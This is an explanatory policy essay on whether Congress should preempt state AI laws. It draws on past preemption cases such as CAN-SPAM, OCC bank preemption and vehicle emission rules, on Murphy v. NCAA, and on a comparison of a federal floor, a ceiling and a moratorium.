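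None of these deadlines had passed by early December 2026, so it was too soon to say whether the companies would meet them. Even if they all do, the effect of the accord will be hard to measure, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety teams, and all six companies signed while Congress was considering bills that would require outside audits of the largest developers.

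## What happened when federal law replaced state law?

The bills that would require outside audits of AI companies would also override some state laws. Congress has often made this kind of exchange. Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed a century of such decisions and found that Congress seldom overrides state rules on a technology without setting a federal rule, and that writing the federal rule often helps Congress decide which state powers it has to override.

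### Planes, cars and food labels

In 1958, after fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules, Congress created the agency that became the FAA and gave it exclusive control of airspace. In 1978, Congress cut back federal regulation of airlines and barred states from regulating their fares, routes and services. Of these cases, this one comes closest to preempting state law without replacing it, because Congress wanted competition to set fares.

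California issued the first American limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Carmakers opposed them, then argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to follow. They asked for national standards only when other states began to consider limits too. Congress authorised federal limits in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, but let California apply for a waiver to keep its own. Carmakers therefore had to meet two standards at most, which they found workable.

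Food manufacturers lobbied for preemption in the late 1980s, when many states were considering bills on nutrition labels. George H. W. Bush's administration doubted that preemption was necessary, and state leaders feared weak federal rules that nobody would enforce. Congress addressed the states' concern by writing strict rules and letting states enforce them but not change them.

Conflict between state laws was the main reason for preemption in these cases, but Congress sometimes acts against a single outlier. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that replaced it. Vermont's was the only such law in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would start once enough other states joined them, and about half the states were considering labels. Most experts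 also thought the food posed no additional risk, so opponents objected to what the rule required as well as to its being different from other states' rules.

Fu and Phillips-Robins identify federal expertise as the remaining justification. Few states could employ thousands of scientists, as the federal medicines agency does, or keep two inspectors at every nuclear plant, as the federal nuclear regulator does.

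These cases show what Congress usually does, which helps in judging claims about precedent. They don't show that residents or companies were better off afterwards, and Fu and Phillips-Robins say Congress has not always struck the right balance. Researchers have measured some of the results in two other cases, on junk email and mortgages.

### The CAN-SPAM Act

By 2003 more than half the states had laws on unsolicited commercial email. The US Congress said in the CAN-SPAM Act that these laws had different requirements and seemed to have failed, partly because an email address does not show where its owner lives, so a law-abiding business could not tell which state's law applied. Judge Preska had made the same point about websites in 1997.

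But companies had found a way to deal with most of the differences between state laws. *Spam Gets Canned* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2003) describes a widely used strategy. A company could be fairly confident of obeying the state laws if it gave valid contact details, wrote honest subject lines and headers, stopped emailing anyone who objected, and labelled its messages as advertisements in the few states that required it.

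The strategy stopped working in September 2003, when California passed an "opt-in" law that would require companies to get a person's consent before emailing them advertisements, unless the person was already a customer or had made an enquiry. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code* (2005), recipients, email providers and the state attorney general could each sue for $1,000 per message, up to $1 million per incident. Delaware had an opt-in law too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Passes Antispam Legislation* (2003). Law Journal Newsletters' *CAN SPAM Act* (2004) reports that California's law drove email marketers to lobby Congress for a less restrictive federal one. Their problem was therefore more like the one food companies had with Vermont's labelling law, a single strict state law, than like having to follow fifty conflicting rules.

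The CAN-SPAM Act took effect on January 1, 2004, the day California's law was due to start. It lets companies email anyone until that person opts out. Messages must have accurate headers and subject lines, a postal address, a notice that they are advertisements and a working way to opt out. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue, but ordinary recipients can't. The Act preempts state laws on commercial email except where they prohibit "falsity or deception". Virginia used its own law to win a nine-year prison sentence against Jeremy Jaynes, whom Government Technology describes as one of the world's top ten spammers. The state's highest court overturned the conviction in 2008 on free-speech grounds.

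The best evidence for the Act comes from the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005). FTC staff tested 100 leading online shops and found that all offered a way to opt out and 89 percent honoured opt-outs. A trade group for email services said the Act had "created a common platform" that made clear to businesses what they could do. But the shops may not have changed much, because companies' strategy under the state laws already included honouring opt-outs.

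Spammers who were already breaking the law mostly ignored the new one. In *CAN SPAM Act* (2009), the criminologist Alex Kigerl cites research by Grimes on more than 1,100 unsolicited emails, which found that 14.3 percent complied six months after the Act took effect and 5.7 percent complied two years later. MX Logic, which sold email filters, found that compliance never rose above 7 percent and stayed below 1 percent in 2006, according to InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*.

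Kigerl pointed out that Grimes had no figures from before the Act. He therefore collected 2.07 million spam messages sent between 1998 and 2008 to email addresses set up to attract them, and tested whether the monthly trend changed in January 2004. He detected no change in the amount of spam or in the share of messages with an opt-out or a postal address. The share with accurate subject lines fell by about nine percentage points. This result is weak because the fall seems to have begun in 2002 and the software's classifications of subject lines often differed from a human reader's.

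The FTC reported that spam had begun to decline, but whether it had depends on the starting date. In one company's figures, spam made up 63 percent of email when the Act passed, then rose before falling to 65 percent in July 2005. People did find less spam in their inboxes, but the FTC gave much of the credit to better filters, which would have improved under state laws too.

Enforcement may have mattered more than the text of the law. In *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, Kigerl (2015) extended his data to 5.5 million messages and again saw no obvious break in 2004. But months with more trials and convictions tended to precede months with less spam, while fines made no apparent difference. This is a correlation, and something else may have caused both. If it reflects a real effect, the limits on who could sue were a drawback of preemption. The California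 attorney general's office told the FTC that it had lost useful state penalties. A computer scientist at Columbia University replied that individual recipients could rarely have traced a spammer anyway.

Nobody knows whether California's law would have worked better, because most of it never took effect. It would probably have stopped many advertisements from legitimate companies, which tend to obey the law, but done less to stop those from criminals. Federal preemption gave legitimate companies one rule to follow, and people who didn't want their advertisements had to opt out of each company's list.

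### National banks and predatory lending

In 1999, states began passing laws against predatory lending, meaning loans on abusive terms that borrowers often could not repay. The laws limited fees and interest rates on risky mortgages, or required lenders to check that borrowers could afford them. About thirty states had such laws by the end of 2007, according to *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* by White, Reid and colleagues.

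In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises banks with a national charter, ruled that these state limits did not apply to those banks. It argued that the growing number of state laws was expensive to follow, especially for smaller banks that operated in several states. The ruling, *Bank activities and operations and real estate lending and appraisals*, did set a federal standard. It prohibited consumer loans that relied mainly on what the bank could get by seizing the borrower's property, without regard to whether the borrower could repay. But this replaced detailed limits with one general rule, enforced by the OCC, which had just excluded the states.

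State-chartered lenders still had to follow state law, which gave researchers something to compare. Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws*, used the differences between states and between types of lender. The logic of such a comparison is simple. Let *N* be the change in defaults on national banks' loans after 2004, and *S* the change for lenders that still had to follow state law. The estimated effect of preemption is:

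(*N* − *S* in states with strict laws) − (*N* − *S* in states without them)

The first subtraction removes anything that affected all lenders in a state, such as a fall in house prices. The second removes anything that affected national banks everywhere, such as a change in their business strategy.

*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version by the same researchers, concluded that preemption directly increased both risky lending and foreclosures, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Columbia Law School study finds*. Roberto Quercia, one of the four researchers, said that lenders with "a regulatory free pass" would take advantage of it.

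The Center for Responsible Lending's *Allowing national banks ignore state lending laws encouraged risky lending* summarises simpler comparisons from the same research. Between 2004 and 2007, national banks' share of the market for subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with poor credit, rose most in states that had restricted these loans, from 9 to 20 percent. In June 2008, the foreclosure rate was 12 percent higher in states without laws against predatory lending than in states with them.

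These figures are not proof. A market share can rise because competitors leave. If national banks made 9 of every 100 subprime loans, and other lenders cut theirs from 91 to 36, the banks' share would rise to 20 percent without the banks making any more loans. Many specialist subprime lenders did fail in 2007. States that passed strict laws may also have differed from other states in house prices, incomes or demand for credit, which would affect foreclosures regardless of the law.

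The more careful comparison accounts for many of these differences, but some risky borrowers may have moved from state-regulated lenders to national banks in the same state. That would make the banks' loans look worse and the other lenders' loans look better, which would exaggerate the total increase in risk. The comparison also leaves out any benefit to people who got a mortgage because of preemption and repaid it.

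Even at a 20 percent share, other lenders made most of the subprime loans in those states, so preemption's effect on the banks' own lending cannot explain most of the crisis. Powell writes in The Regulatory Review that national banks also provided much of the money for other subprime lenders, which these comparisons would not show. On balance, the research suggests that preemption made lending riskier, but it does not support a precise estimate of how much.

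Congress seems to have been persuaded. As Powell notes, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited the OCC's power to preempt state consumer laws. It also left states free to regulate alongside federal banking law where the two do not conflict.

### Can Congress ban state laws without replacing them?

The OCC had written a rule for banks, but the AI moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 contained no rules for AI companies. That omission raised both a constitutional and a practical question.

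Congress can regulate people and companies but cannot give orders to state governments, a rule courts call the anti-commandeering doctrine. The Supreme Court used this doctrine in 1992 to strike down a law that made states take ownership of radioactive waste if they failed to arrange for its disposal, and in 1997 to stop Congress from making local police carry out background checks on gun buyers.

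Murphy v. NCAA (2018) applied the doctrine to a ban on state legislation. A 1992 federal law prohibited most states, including New Jersey, from authorising sports betting, but did not make betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey wanted to legalise it. The Court held that Congress cannot forbid a state to pass a law, just as it cannot order a state to pass one, and called the distinction between the two "empty". It said that a valid preemption clause must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and must regulate private parties rather than states. On this view, a law that only forbids states to regulate AI is an order to state legislatures.

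Hung (2026) argues in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the 2025 moratorium would have had the same practical effect as an unconstitutional command. Hung accepts that it would not have formally commanded the states, because it would only have stopped them from acting. That may concede too much, since *Murphy* also concerned a prohibition. Hung contrasts the moratorium with the Clean Air Act, under which a federal agency sets air-quality standards and each state plans how to meet them.

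Supporters have a good reply, also from Murphy. The Court treated the Airline Deregulation Act as valid even though its wording, that a state "may not enact or enforce" certain laws, sounds like an order to states. It did so because the act gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes, subject only to federal limits. Congress could give companies a right to develop AI free of state rules in the same way. Supporters can also point to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which has restricted state taxes since 1998. Or, because states may refuse a grant, Congress could offer them money on condition that they hold off on regulating AI, as Ted Cruz's version of the moratorium did.

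Castro answers the states' rights complaint by saying that selling AI services online is interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. His argument meets the first of Murphy's conditions but not the second, because New Jersey did not win by arguing that betting was a local matter. It is unclear whether a court would accept a right for AI companies that came with almost no federal limits, and the Supreme Court has never decided such a case. Congress can avoid the problem by putting real duties on the companies, as the FRONTIER Act would.

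### A floor, a ceiling and a moratorium compared

Suppose a federal law requires AI developers to publish safety plans, and one state also wants outside auditors to check whether developers follow their plans. Whether the state can require those audits depends on the kind of preemption Congress chooses. The last row of the table instead shows a moratorium, like the one proposed in 2025, that places no federal duty on developers.

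| | In the state that wants audits | In other states | If published plans prove inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | Publish a plan and undergo audits | Publish a plan | Any state can add a requirement |
| Federal ceiling | Publish a plan | Publish a plan | Only the federal government can add one |
| Moratorium alone | Neither | Neither | States must wait until the ban ends |

If Congress passed the publishing duty and a moratorium together, it would create a ceiling with an end date. The reach of a ceiling also depends on its wording. If it covers only "safety plans", the state can argue that an audit isn't one, and a court will have to decide.

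The cost of a federal floor depends on how many states add their own requirements to it. One audit of a model sold nationally could protect people in every state. But if five states each required their own auditor, the company would pay five times for much the same work. Congress could reduce this cost by requiring states to accept one another's audits.

The older cases suggest other compromises. Congress could copy the 1967 law on car emissions and let one state apply for permission to require audits, which would limit companies to two standards. Or it could copy the nutrition-label law by writing a demanding national rule and letting state attorneys general enforce it. The second approach would have answered one of the main complaints about the OCC, which Illinois's former attorney general accused of being "lax in its efforts to protect consumers".

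### National AI rules or shared authority?

In his testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) argued for national rules on AI development. He said that one state's rules affect the rest of the country, and that state officials lack the classified intelligence they might need to judge a model's dangers. He also warned that states could end up with dozens of definitions of terms such as "high risk" and "consequential decision". He wanted Congress to preempt state rules on advanced models and state requirements for algorithmic bias audits, but to let states punish harmful uses of AI under their general laws. He also proposed a standing federal working group to coordinate other matters with the states, such as definitions for child-safety laws.

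Castro compares this division to bicycle regulation, in which a state can make cyclists wear helmets but does not regulate how manufacturers design the bicycle. The comparison works well for a general-purpose model, but less well for a system built for one regulated purpose, such as screening tenants, because a rule about using that system is almost a rule about its design.

Fu and Phillips-Robins draw a similar line between development and use, but they are much more sympathetic to state regulation. They suggest that Congress start with national security risks and transparency, and revisit the boundary as it learns more.

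One argument for shared authority is that Congress can learn from state laws. Powell cites Tennessee's law on artists' voices, which helped turn Senator Marsha Blackburn against the moratorium. Without that law, Congress might not have noticed what it was about to remove. Hung proposes that Congress set minimum standards and offer waivers, so that states can try stricter rules without each starting from nothing.

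The two sides disagree most about timing. Castro wants Congress to preempt state laws even before it writes its own. He argues that advocates of regulation now have no reason to compromise in Congress, because they can take their proposals to the friendliest state legislature.

But preemption would also remove companies' reason to compromise, because an industry that would rather have no rules can wait once Congress has removed the state laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress is most likely to regulate when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal rule. Carmakers in the 1960s and email marketers in 2003 asked for federal rules because of the state laws they faced.
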